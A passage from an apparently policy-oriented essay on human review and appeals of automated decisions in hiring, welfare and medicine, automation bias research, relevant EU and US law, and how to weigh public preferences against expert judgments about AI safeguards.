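They may also have answered too quickly to consider how the features worked together. Judging by the average payment and hourly rate, people spent about five minutes on the whole survey. Someone in a hurry could treat each "available" as a point in a system's favor without asking what an appeal would do about a 30% error rate. The preference for "AI suggests" over "AI screens first" fits this explanation. It stayed at about 3 points whatever the error rate, even though a human who sees every application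 is most useful when the AI makes many mistakes. Researchers could test whether people value appeals for their own sake in the usual way, by telling them how many errors an appeal corrects and including cases where it corrects none.

The features also had no drawbacks. Systems with appeals weren't slower, and applicants didn't have to gather documents or wait weeks for an answer, so real appeals might be less attractive.

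Even so, the results give employers reason to doubt that better software will make up for the loss of a chance to appeal. Employers can't detect the problem by counting applications, because some people apply to companies whose methods they object to. On a five-point scale, job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers have a right to decide this way averaged 2.85.

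### Four kinds of decision

Unlike job seekers, who can usually apply elsewhere, defendants can't choose another court. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) compared attitudes to human and software decisions across four settings. Between April and August 2025, they asked 777 US participants from Prolific about one setting each. Participants rated how acceptable it was for a human or software to decide, rating each separately, then chose between pairs of goals that software might not be able to meet together. The table shows percentages.

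| | Prison sentence | Mortgage | Hiring | Medical insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision acceptable | 46 | 73 | 76 | 49 |
| Automated decision acceptable | 33 | 46 | 44 | 48 |
| Chose accuracy over avoiding bias | 80 | 75 | 68 | 78 |
| Chose accuracy over preventing tampering | 60 | 74 | 72 | 68 |

In a study by Bosri and colleagues, participants significantly preferred human decisions to automated ones in every setting except insurance. In their comments, they wanted someone to consider what the data left out, such as a young adult or immigrant who hasn't had time to build a credit history, or an offender who has changed. They also worried that human decision-makers could be biased, in a bad mood or under pressure to meet quotas. People who distrust both humans and automated systems may want each to check the other, but the study only compared human decisions with automated ones.

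The large majorities who chose accuracy over avoiding bias should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers' example of bias was software that favored brunettes, and the option with no bias gave highly incorrect results. Few people have reason to fear discrimination by hair color. If the example had involved race or disability, more participants might have accepted errors to avoid bias. Many also considered inaccurate results unfair, so they may not have thought that choosing accuracy meant giving up fairness.

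Participants' views on privacy varied more between settings. In hiring, 76% put avoiding bias ahead of hiding whose records had trained the software, and 63% did so for prison sentences. For mortgages, 60% put privacy first. But the private information at risk also differed, from a criminal record in hiring to wealth in sentencing and membership of a minority in mortgages. Some participants thought employers should know about criminal records anyway, so the type of information may have mattered more than the type of decision.

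### Do reviewers catch the errors?

People who ask for a human presumably expect that person to notice when the AI is wrong. In several experiments, reviewers mostly followed it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favored no racial group, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI strongly favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

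The candidates had similar qualifications, so following the AI didn't mean choosing someone obviously worse. The experiment shows that people defer when they have little reason to prefer any candidate. A reviewer would have had to notice a pattern across several choices to detect the bias, so a biased recommendation can cause harm unnoticed in close decisions like these.

Professional experience and a warning may not stop reviewers from following discriminatory AI advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality,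 and a third received advice from an AI that favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI.

They had a possible reason to do so, because their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' own tests. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Even an attentive reviewer can let discrimination through if the employer rewards something else.

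Human review can also undo a good recommendation. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because professionals sometimes overrode it to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

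The largest drop in accuracy occurred in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

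| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These figures cover only cases where the AI is wrong, so they don't measure whether radiologists do better or worse with AI overall. Hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that misled doctors three times in ten. If errors were rarer, good suggestions could help more than bad ones hurt, although reviewers might also become less watchful.

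Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to trust automated output over contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An organization can change all three.

### A reviewer in name only

Critics object that a weak reviewer may be worse than none, because people stop worrying about a system once they hear that a human checks it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that developers answer concerns about AI by promising a "human in the loop" but don't examine closely enough what that person can do. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer signs off on decisions but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change them.

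According to a public register of government algorithms, a welfare tool called Avola only supports caseworkers, who have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because a caseworker may not understand what influenced the tool's output, or may feel unable to disagree with something that managers present as neutral. If the caseworker misses an error, someone could wrongly lose a benefit. This analysis does not measure how often the safeguard fails.

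The hiring experiment strengthens the objection. Job seekers gave four times as much weight to a human decision-maker as to a bias audit, although they didn't know how carefully that person would work. A company could therefore gain more approval by hiring a cheap, ineffective reviewer than by paying for an expensive audit that finds discrimination.

### Authority, time and information

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, which organizations can fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out several conditions that reviewers need. They need to know that they may override the AI, and the resulting delays must not harm their careers. Their training needs to include cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. When they make a decision, they also need to see how confident the AI is, what influenced its answer and where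 it tends to fail.

How well a reviewer can check a decision depends on the information they see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that learns from 1,000 earlier applicants and scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. A reviewer who sees only a score of 40 has nothing to check, but if they can read the transcript and see which answers lowered the score, they can at least judge whether those answers matter for the job.

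There is some evidence that well-designed review works. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking whether debt cases meet the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the person sued doesn't respond. The tool pointed reviewers to the relevant evidence in the documents. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt.

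Human review probably works better for court papers than for hiring, because a reviewer can open a document and check whether the balance matches, but nobody can look up whether an applicant will be good at a job. Benefit decisions often include both kinds of question. A caseworker can verify a claimant's income but may have to judge how far an illness limits the claimant's ability to work.

Time is the hardest condition to meet. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that meaningful review of general-purpose AI takes up the time the AI was supposed to save. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarize a case file has to read the file to be sure the summary left nothing out. The debt study shows that review can sometimes be both faster and better, but citations only help reviewers check what the AI included, and finding omissions still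 takes work. Time pressure can become extreme at companies that build the most capable models, where people review less than 0.01% of what internal AI agents do, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

Outsiders trying to tell real review from a formality can check how often reviewers reject an algorithm's recommendations, as *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) does. If reviewers never reject any, something is probably wrong, but a low rate is hard to interpret. If software makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions and reviewers overturn 2 of the 100, they may have caught two of the mistakes or reversed two correct decisions.

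An organization could learn more by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. It should also include correct recommendations, since the banking and hiring professionals showed that overriding an AI can introduce bias. If reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the AI's, the organization can also measure how often the AI's judgment changes their minds, and in which direction.

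### Appeals reach only some of the mistakes

An appeal lets the person affected point out what the reviewer missed, but only if they know about the decision, suspect a mistake and have the energy to challenge it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to US food assistance, cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. For example, if 10 of every 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal and the agency corrects 8 of those cases, 92 mistakes remain.

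Job seekers valued bias audits least, yet audits can find some of the mistakes that nobody appeals. A good audit could lead an agency to fix its software for everyone, including people who never learn that it harmed them. But an audit doesn't give a particular applicant another hearing, so a government that wants both benefits can't simply choose whichever of audits and appeals is more effective.

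Appeals also differ greatly in quality. The study of US welfare systems grades them from 0 to 3. An appeal that exists only on paper gets a 0, and one that leaves the burden and cost with the recipient gets a 1. To get a 2, an appeal must work and must suspend any penalty until it is over. That suspension could let a family keep paying its rent while it waits. A 3 also requires the state to bear the cost of its errors.

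Redress for automated decisions can take years. Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, automatically accused people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and the legal fight continued until 2024. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists a $20 million outcome in one of the cases.

That paper argues that people need a right to evidence as well as an explanation. For example, a claimant who is told that the software found "unreported income" has an explanation, but can't refute it without seeing which records the software used. Challengers gained full access to evidence and achieved accountability in the paper's benefit cases on Michigan's system, Idaho's Medicaid decisions and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients. These cases don't prove that access was decisive, since challengers with strong cases may also be more likely to win disclosure. California's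 mass lockouts from unemployment benefits were reversed without such access.

### What the law gives a person

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Because of the word "solely", organizations may be tempted to avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who approves everything. In the UK, whose data protection law has similar roots, the Information Commissioner's Office says human input must be "meaningful".

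The EU's AI Act puts duties on organizations for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which include some used in recruitment and some that affect people's access to credit and benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to allow effective human oversight, and Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

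Even then, it may be hard to show that a reviewer deferred too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody may know what the correct, unbiased decision would have been, and suggests that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Records of how reviewers handled cases with known errors would give those experts evidence.

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools and a notice telling applicants how to request an alternative process, as Wang and colleagues explain. It doesn't require the employer to provide that process. The law therefore guarantees only one of the procedures in the experiment, the audit, which job seekers valued least.

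## How to tell a misunderstanding from a difference in values

Residents of a city might want a person to review every parking fine that software issues, while the city's technical adviser would rather spend the money on testing the software. If the residents believe the software gets one fine in three wrong, and the true figure is one in a hundred, learning the true figure may change their minds. If they already know it and still want a person to hear them out, more information won't change their minds.

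Residents who are wrong about the error rate have a factual disagreement with the adviser, which would end if both sides held the same correct beliefs about what a safeguard does, costs or makes possible. If residents want a hearing regardless, they differ from the adviser in values and would still disagree even if both sides accepted all the same facts. The adviser may also be the one who has the facts wrong, for instance about how many drivers pay a wrongful fine because an appeal takes too long.

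### Why experts and the public might judge risks differently

Researchers argued about this distinction long before AI, mostly over hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. The psychologist Paul Slovic had people rate hazards on qualities such as dread, familiarity and whether exposure is voluntary. He concluded that ordinary people care about these qualities as well as the number of deaths, so they can disagree with experts without being mistaken. Several of these qualities are relevant to AI, since it is new and a job applicant, for example, rarely chooses whether software screens an application.

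In *The Laws of Fear*, a 2001 draft about Slovic's research, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the evidence didn't show that the public had a "rival rationality" of this kind. Saying that people fear a hazard because they dread it is nearly circular. "Voluntary" is also unclear, since many people can't get to work without driving, while shoppers can avoid most pesticides by choosing other food. Slovic's data showed that lay people systematically misjudged numbers of deaths, so some of their disagreement with experts could be error. Sunstein thought experts generally knew more and paid more attention to benefits. But he called experts who consider only the number of lives "genuinely obtuse", and he wanted policy to reflect the values people still hold after thinking them through.

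Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied to Sunstein's 2005 book, *Laws of Fear*, in *Fear of Democracy*. By their account, the book recommended leaving risk regulation to politically insulated experts who weigh costs against benefits. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), which presents Kahan's research, Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and expected experts to reason more deliberately. Kahan and colleagues argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldviews, or ideas about how society should work. If so, leaving decisions to experts would keep some of the public's errors out of policy, but also its view of what a good society looks like.

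The same tendency could explain why experts disagree with one another. Kahan and Slovic (2006) wrote in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade popular "(not to mention expert)" assessments of risk. If so, we can't assume that experts rely on facts and the public on values when the two groups disagree.

Evidence on whether this applies to AI is limited. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology didn't predict support for regulating AI, while seeing AI as a high risk did. That seems to count against Kahan, but left and right are only a rough measure of worldviews. A worldview could also influence how risky someone thinks AI is.

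### Are experts more accurate?

Some researchers doubt that experts and the public clearly differ in how they judge risk. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public or more accurately. Many of the studies hadn't measured accuracy. The groups also differed in more than expertise. The same was true in a later study of the millennium bug, where 93% of the experts and 63% of the lay people were male, and 88% of the experts and 41% of the lay people were highly educated.

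These differences predict views on risk among people with similar expertise. Slovic found that female toxicologists in Britain rated risks as more serious than their male colleagues did. Pew Research Center found a similar divide between male and female AI experts. In a mostly male sample of experts, gender may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of expertise.

*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) avoided most of these problems by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military schools, although the trainees were about ten years younger. The experienced pilots averaged 2,412 flying hours and the trainees 55. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 incidents from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots' ratings matched the incidents' relative frequencies more closely, which suggests that expertise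 can improve judgment.

But risk depends on severity as well as frequency. The experienced pilots gave lightning strikes an average rating of 48.5, and the trainees 68.9. If the trainees were thinking about how bad a strike would be rather than how often one happens, they may have known as much about lightning as the pilots but answered a different question.

Drawing on work by Bolger and Wright, Thomson and colleagues also explain that expert judgment is likely to be accurate when the task resembles what the experts do in their jobs, and when they have good data and learn how their earlier judgments turned out. Wright, Bolger and Rowe write in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often get probabilities wrong when data and feedback are poor. An engineer who tests a chatbot's filters every day soon learns which attacks get through. Nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting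 a catastrophe that has never happened, or employment 20 years from now. How far to trust experts on the facts therefore depends on the claim.

These theories suggest different ways to investigate why the public and experts disagree about a safeguard. If the public is simply mistaken, correct information should narrow the disagreement, but it might not if worldviews affect how people interpret the evidence. If Slovic is right, people may keep their preferences even when they accept the experts' figures. The six questions below test for these and other explanations. They're best asked in order, because the answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

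### Did both groups answer the same question?

The first step is to compare the questionnaires to see whether both groups had the same safeguard, harm and alternatives in mind, and the same information about cost. This resolves many apparent disagreements, such as the one over appeals, which weren't on the list of 27 measures that experts rated.

The same wording can mean different things to different people. Sunstein points out that two people could agree on the statistical risk of harm and still give it different scores on a seven-point scale, because one is more worried by it. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a number, such as how many of every 100 loan refusals people think are wrong.

 

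Brauner and colleagues asked about likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value separately, which helps to show whether experts and the public disagree about what will happen or about how good it would be. But their risk question was about risk to the respondent personally, so a professor and a clerk could agree on what AI will do to office work and still correctly report different risks. They dropped a question about risk to society because the answers correlated very strongly with those about personal risk, though the gap between experts and the public might still have been smaller or larger for risk to society.

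Numerical answers can mislead too. Sunstein cites research in which people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, which would also cover terrorism.

### Does the gap shrink when people learn more?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, learn what a safeguard does and costs. If their views move toward the experts', misunderstanding probably explains part of the gap. Experts should also receive information, such as how long a real appeal takes.

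An experiment on job loss shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but didn't meaningfully change support for retraining or a universal basic income.

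The earlier dates also barely changed people's predictions of when job losses would happen, so people may not have believed the forecast. In that case, the experiment can't show what they would want if they did believe it, or whether their support for these policies depends on values rather than forecasts. Researchers should check that the information changed people's beliefs before they interpret its effect on preferences. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the survey is from March 2024. People may find such forecasts more believable now.

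A gap can also shrink for the wrong reasons. Slovic found that people who learned that something had large benefits came to see it as less risky, even though they had learned nothing about its risks. Someone who hears that audits work well might likewise assume they are cheap. Sunstein also describes research in which people who heard competing accounts of a danger moved toward the more alarming one.

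Information about AI doesn't always make people more relaxed about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies in which support for regulation tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as discrimination by automated systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, though this may be because people who already worry about AI read more about it. A developer who educates the public about AI may therefore not see demand for safeguards fall.

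The experiment by Dreksler and colleagues on AI systems with subjective experience is weak evidence that shared information can close a gap between researchers and the public. Researchers supported the imagined project more than the public did, but support was almost equal once both groups learned that the project had no safeguards. Perhaps more of the researchers had assumed that safeguards existed. Chance could also explain much of the change, so the experiment needs repeating.

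### Does the preference survive when outcomes are equal?

Suppose two welfare systems wrongly refuse the same number of people, cost the same and take equally long, but only one has a person making the decisions. If the public prefers the system with the person and experts don't care which one the government uses, the groups probably differ in values. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues came close to this test, since job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system made few errors or many.

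But people may not believe the outcomes are equal. A claimant who reads that both systems make five mistakes in every 100 decisions might suspect the software's mistakes fall mostly on people like her. Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought would happen under each system, and see whether the preference remains among those who believed the description.

The description may also leave out an outcome that people care about. Sunstein cites data showing that people will pay significantly more to prevent deaths from cancer than deaths from heart disease. They seem to value some lives more than others if we count only deaths, but the outcomes also differ in how much people suffer before they die. Similarly, a claimant who waits months without an explanation is worse off than one who gets a prompt answer, even if both are eventually paid.

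### Does it follow who bears the harm?

People can agree on what AI will do to society and still want different safeguards because they expect different things to happen to them. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% expected harm, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. Both groups could be right, since each was predicting the effects on its own members.

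Researchers can test this explanation by comparing people who have the same expertise but different exposure. If AI researchers who fear for their own jobs want the same protections as worried office workers, exposure probably matters more than expertise. Researchers can also ask Sunstein's two questions about voluntary risks, which are whether people know about the risk and how hard it would be to avoid. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't easily apply somewhere that doesn't use it.

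Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. But people who are already afraid of AI may be more likely to expect it to affect them. Occupation is a more objective measure, and it had no significant association with support for regulation. This is evidence against a simple self-interest explanation, although the question was about regulating AI in general, so occupation could still matter for rules that protect particular jobs.

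When the public and experts disagree because one group is more exposed to a risk, teaching the public more won't close the gap. The two sides may even agree that people who lose their jobs deserve help. A government would still have to decide how to divide the costs, and compensation might settle the dispute better than an explanation would.

### Does it come from distrust of whoever would run the safeguard?

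Someone may reject a safeguard because they expect the organization in charge to run it badly or abuse it. Slovic observed that people tend to see X-rays as beneficial and fairly safe, but nuclear power as dangerous and less useful, although both involve radiation. He thought trust in the people who manage a technology was an important part of the explanation.

The simplest test is to keep the safeguard the same and change who runs it. In the lay media study, people agreed more with fact checking by news publishers than with a government requirement for it. A large difference of this kind suggests that the public and experts could agree on the safeguard if an acceptable body ran it.

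Low trust doesn't necessarily explain a preference. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology firms or government. People who trust these institutions may want rules just as much as people who don't.

Distrust can also be correct. A resident who expects an auditor to overlook problems because the developer pays its fees is making a factual claim, which the auditor's record could support or refute. Another resident might object to a private company having an auditor's power even if it always did the job well, which is a difference in values. Researchers can separate the two by asking people how likely the auditor is to do its job properly, and then whether they would accept it if its record were excellent.

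### Do the experts have interests or blind spots?

Experts can personally gain or lose from a safeguard. An employee of an AI company might underestimate the benefits of a rule that delays the company's products, and a professional auditor might overestimate the benefits of audits. One check is to compare experts who have similar knowledge but different employers. Pew found that university experts were more skeptical of companies than experts in private business were.

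People can have blind spots without a financial interest. In the same survey, 75% of experts thought the people who design AI took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% said so about women's. Experience can also create blind spots. Among the pilots and trainees in Thomson and colleagues' study, those with more flying hours tended to choose riskier options in imagined situations, possibly because their skill had made them overconfident. An AI researcher who has handled many minor failures might similarly underestimate how a failure would affect someone with less knowledge.

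This question is easy to misuse, because a person's interest in the outcome doesn't make their claim false. A company engineer who calls a safeguard unworkable may be one of the few people who have tried to build it. It is sensible to ask for evidence and have an independent specialist check it. The same standard should apply to members of the public, who also have interests.

### Truck drivers and other jobs

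The disagreement over truck drivers is mostly about a forecast. Pew found that 62% of experts expected truck-driving jobs to decline, but only 33% of the public did. At most 26% of the public were unsure about any one occupation. Even if that many were unsure about truck drivers, only about 45% of those with an opinion would have expected losses, which is still below the experts' 62%.

Events should eventually show who was right, but only if people agree on what to measure. The number of drivers alone wouldn't settle it, because that number could fall if companies move freight by rail, or rise if trade grows faster than automation. Pew's experts specialized in AI and related topics, so many may know more about self-driving software than about the freight industry. If the experts are right, the public is underestimating the problem, and this misunderstanding may lead people to ask for too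 little help for drivers.

Concern about job loss in general is more mixed. The first two columns below show Pew's percentages, and the last shows the ratio between them, assuming everyone who was highly concerned also expected fewer jobs.

| | Expect fewer jobs | Highly concerned about job loss | Concerned per 100 who expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 64 | 56 | 88 |
| Experts | 39 | 25 | 64 |

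The gap in concern between the public and experts is 31 percentage points. If the share of experts who expect fewer jobs matched the public's 64%, and 64% of those experts were still concerned, then 41% of all experts would be concerned. The gap would shrink to 15 points, so the different forecasts would account for 16 of the 31 points. If the public instead shared the experts' forecast, 34% of the public would be concerned and the gap would shrink to 9 points, so the forecasts would account for 22 points.

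By this rough calculation, forecasts explain between 50% and 70% of the gap. The assumption behind it isn't quite right, because a person can expect the total number of jobs to stay the same and still worry about who will lose theirs. Researchers with access to individual answers could check how closely that expectation and that worry are related.

The remaining 9 to 15 points could come from exposure to job loss, values or both. To separate these, researchers could compare experts with members of the public who have equally secure jobs, and ask everyone how concerned they would be if AI eliminated one job in ten. If the gap disappeared, differences in exposure and forecasts would explain it, but if it remained, the public might care more about keeping people in work.

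### Labels on all AI-made posts

In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025), 71% of 1,509 US adults favored requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified, and 6% were opposed. But Barnett and colleagues, acting as the expert panel for their own follow-up study, rated labels on AI-generated social media posts as not viable because nobody can reliably identify all such posts.

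The two results don't directly conflict. Verasight asked whether people wanted labels, not whether a platform could find every post that needed one. The panel also thought it would be cheap for news publishers to disclose their own use of AI, and lay raters' agreement with that proposal averaged 7 out of 7. A publisher knows when it has used AI, but a social media company often has to guess whether the person posting has used it.

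Technology can help by marking content when it is created. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) describes three approaches, each with limitations: hidden signals called watermarks, digital fingerprints, and cryptographic metadata that travels with a file. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form as far as technically feasible. Such a rule could greatly increase the number of labeled posts, but it can't guarantee a label on content from someone who avoids or removes the marks.

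Software that guesses which posts came from AI has a different problem, which is that some of its guesses are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 posts were made by AI, a detector that catches 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others will label 180 posts correctly and 40 incorrectly. Almost one label in five will be wrong, and 20 AI posts will have no label. Supporters might accept those errors or might prefer no labels to unreliable ones, and a pollster could find out by giving them the figures.

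People may also disagree about what labels are for. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested labels on AI-generated policy messages with 1,601 Americans and found that the labels didn't make the messages less persuasive. That finding matters much more to someone who wants labels to protect voters from persuasion than to someone who thinks people have a right to know what made the message.

### Government penalties for fake news

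Lay raters gave an average agreement score of 5.8 out of 7 to the proposal that government should take legal action against news organizations that spread fake news. The expert panel rated it not viable because punishing fake news would interfere with freedom of speech and the press. The panel's objection is partly a claim about the law, which specialists can check, and partly a judgment about how much protection false speech deserves.

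The legal answer depends on the country and on what "fake news" means. Democracies already allow some lawsuits over false statements, such as defamation cases, so a narrow proposal might be lawful even if a broad one isn't. Some lay raters may have been thinking of something like defamation, while the panel was thinking of a government that punishes journalists for errors. Both groups would need to judge the same written rule before anyone could call this a difference in values.

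If the gap remained, researchers could explain that the rule might discourage accurate reporting and ask again. They could also ask supporters whether they would want a government they oppose to have the same power. Supporters who then change their minds may value free speech as much as the panel does, but may have assumed that only people they trust would enforce the rule.

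## How much weight to give each side

The public and experts still disagree about some safeguards after accepting the same facts, and many decisions can't wait for researchers to find out whether a particular disagreement would persist. A developer that can afford only three safeguards has to choose them, and its choice depends on how much weight it gives to public preferences and expert judgments. There are good arguments for at least four ways to set those weights, but each has problems when applied to real safeguards.

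### Let experts choose the means and the public the ends

Under this rule, people give input only on what they know. An engineer can find out whether a filter stops requests for malware, but engineering gives them no special insight into how bad it is when software rejects a qualified applicant.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, from the California Law Review, takes a similar view of the largest questions. It discusses Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its chatbot Claude should behave, and argues that no company document can settle whether AI should identify bombing targets. That is "a question for legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics." It adds that a very thorough document can make such questions look settled when people should still be debating them.

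The rule works for choices that users never notice, such as which software a filter runs on, but it works less well for appeals. The job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed probably valued appeals for reasons beyond correcting mistakes. An employer that asked applicants only about their goals would learn that they want fair and accurate decisions. Its experts might then recommend better software and no appeals. If people will experience a safeguard directly, the employer should ask them about the safeguard as well as the goal.

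### Give a say to those who bear the risk

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology." Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that most people wouldn't make that trade if they had a say, and that nobody elected Altman to make it. This argument doesn't depend on the public knowing more than Altman. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient, but still needs the patient's consent because the patient is the one who might die.

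Altman was explaining his company's approach to strict safety guardrails, where consent is much harder to get than for surgery. A strict filter blocks some harmless chemistry questions, which mostly bothers users. But a loose filter can endanger people who have never used the chatbot, so a developer that consults only its customers leaves out many of those at risk. It can't require everyone's permission either, because a single refusal would block the product for everybody, including patients who might benefit from research that the chatbot speeds up. Those patients also bear a risk if the filter is too strict.

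People can only have a say in such risks collectively. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly could hear from people likely to be harmed and people likely to benefit, but companies could ignore its decisions unless governments enforced them.

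Polls are a poor way to give the public a say. Austin cites one in which 63% of Americans favored a pause in AI development and data center construction so that safeguards could be introduced, but some of them may have wanted only one of those pauses. Until a better institution exists, a developer can at least consult bystanders as well as customers, and it shouldn't decide alone how much danger is acceptable for people who never chose its product.

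### Treat public preference as a limit

If a company scores hiring systems by adding points for accuracy and popularity, a sufficiently accurate system can get the highest score even though no person makes the decisions. The company can prevent this by treating the public's view as a limit. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone who gets a job or a loan, so the company would rule out systems that do this and choose the best of the rest.

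The argument for limits is that people may refuse to give up some things, whatever they would get in return. But a poll can't show this unless it tells people what they would get. For example, a hospital that had treated UK survey respondents' demand for explanations as a limit would have ruled out the stroke software that most of the British jurors chose.

Limits that most people support can also hurt a minority. One participant in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise was visually impaired and relied heavily on AI, so a broad restriction could hurt that person much more than it would hurt most voters. Before a developer treats a preference as a limit, it should check that people still hold the preference after hearing the drawbacks, and find out who would be harmed.

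### Let experts veto what can't work

A popular safeguard that doesn't work can leave people worse off, because they may take more risks if they think it protects them. In the follow-up study by Barnett and colleagues, labels on all AI-made social media posts had the sixth-highest lay score of 31 measures against political manipulation, but the expert panel vetoed the labels as technically impossible.

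That was reasonable for the proposal as written, but a platform could still label the AI-made posts it can identify. If experts reject the whole idea, the public loses this workable version too. A veto should therefore apply to one precise version and come with a written reason, so others can check whether the experts think the proposal is impossible or just dislike it. The panel's objection to penalties for fake news, for example, was partly moral.

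### A formula with adjustable weights

Barnett and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a formula. They used it to score packages of measures against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. A package's score is

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is perceived harm reduction, C is cost, and D is how much lay raters want the measures. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1.

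To estimate M, a language model takes three short stories about the harm and rewrites them as if a law had introduced the package. It then rates the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, each from 1 to 5, in the original and rewritten stories. The drop in severity counts for 65% of M and the drop in the number of people affected for 35%. If the severity rating fell from 4 to 2.5 and the rating for people affected fell from 3 to 2, M would be 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1, or about 1.3.

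For C, an expert panel rates each measure's cost from 1 (low) to 3 (high), or gives it a 4 if it is legally or technically nonviable. A single 4 from any panelist removes the measure. For D, the researchers multiply the average priority that lay raters gave a measure, from 1 to 3, by their average agreement with it, from 1 to 7. These are the four measures against political manipulation that the paper uses as examples:

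| Measure | Lay score (priority × agreement) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers disclose any use of AI in stories | 2.82 × 7.00 = 19.74 | 1 |
| Schools strengthen digital literacy | 2.75 × 6.56 = 18.04 | 3 |
| Social media companies give users more control of their feeds | 2.36 × 6.21 = 14.66 | 1.75 |
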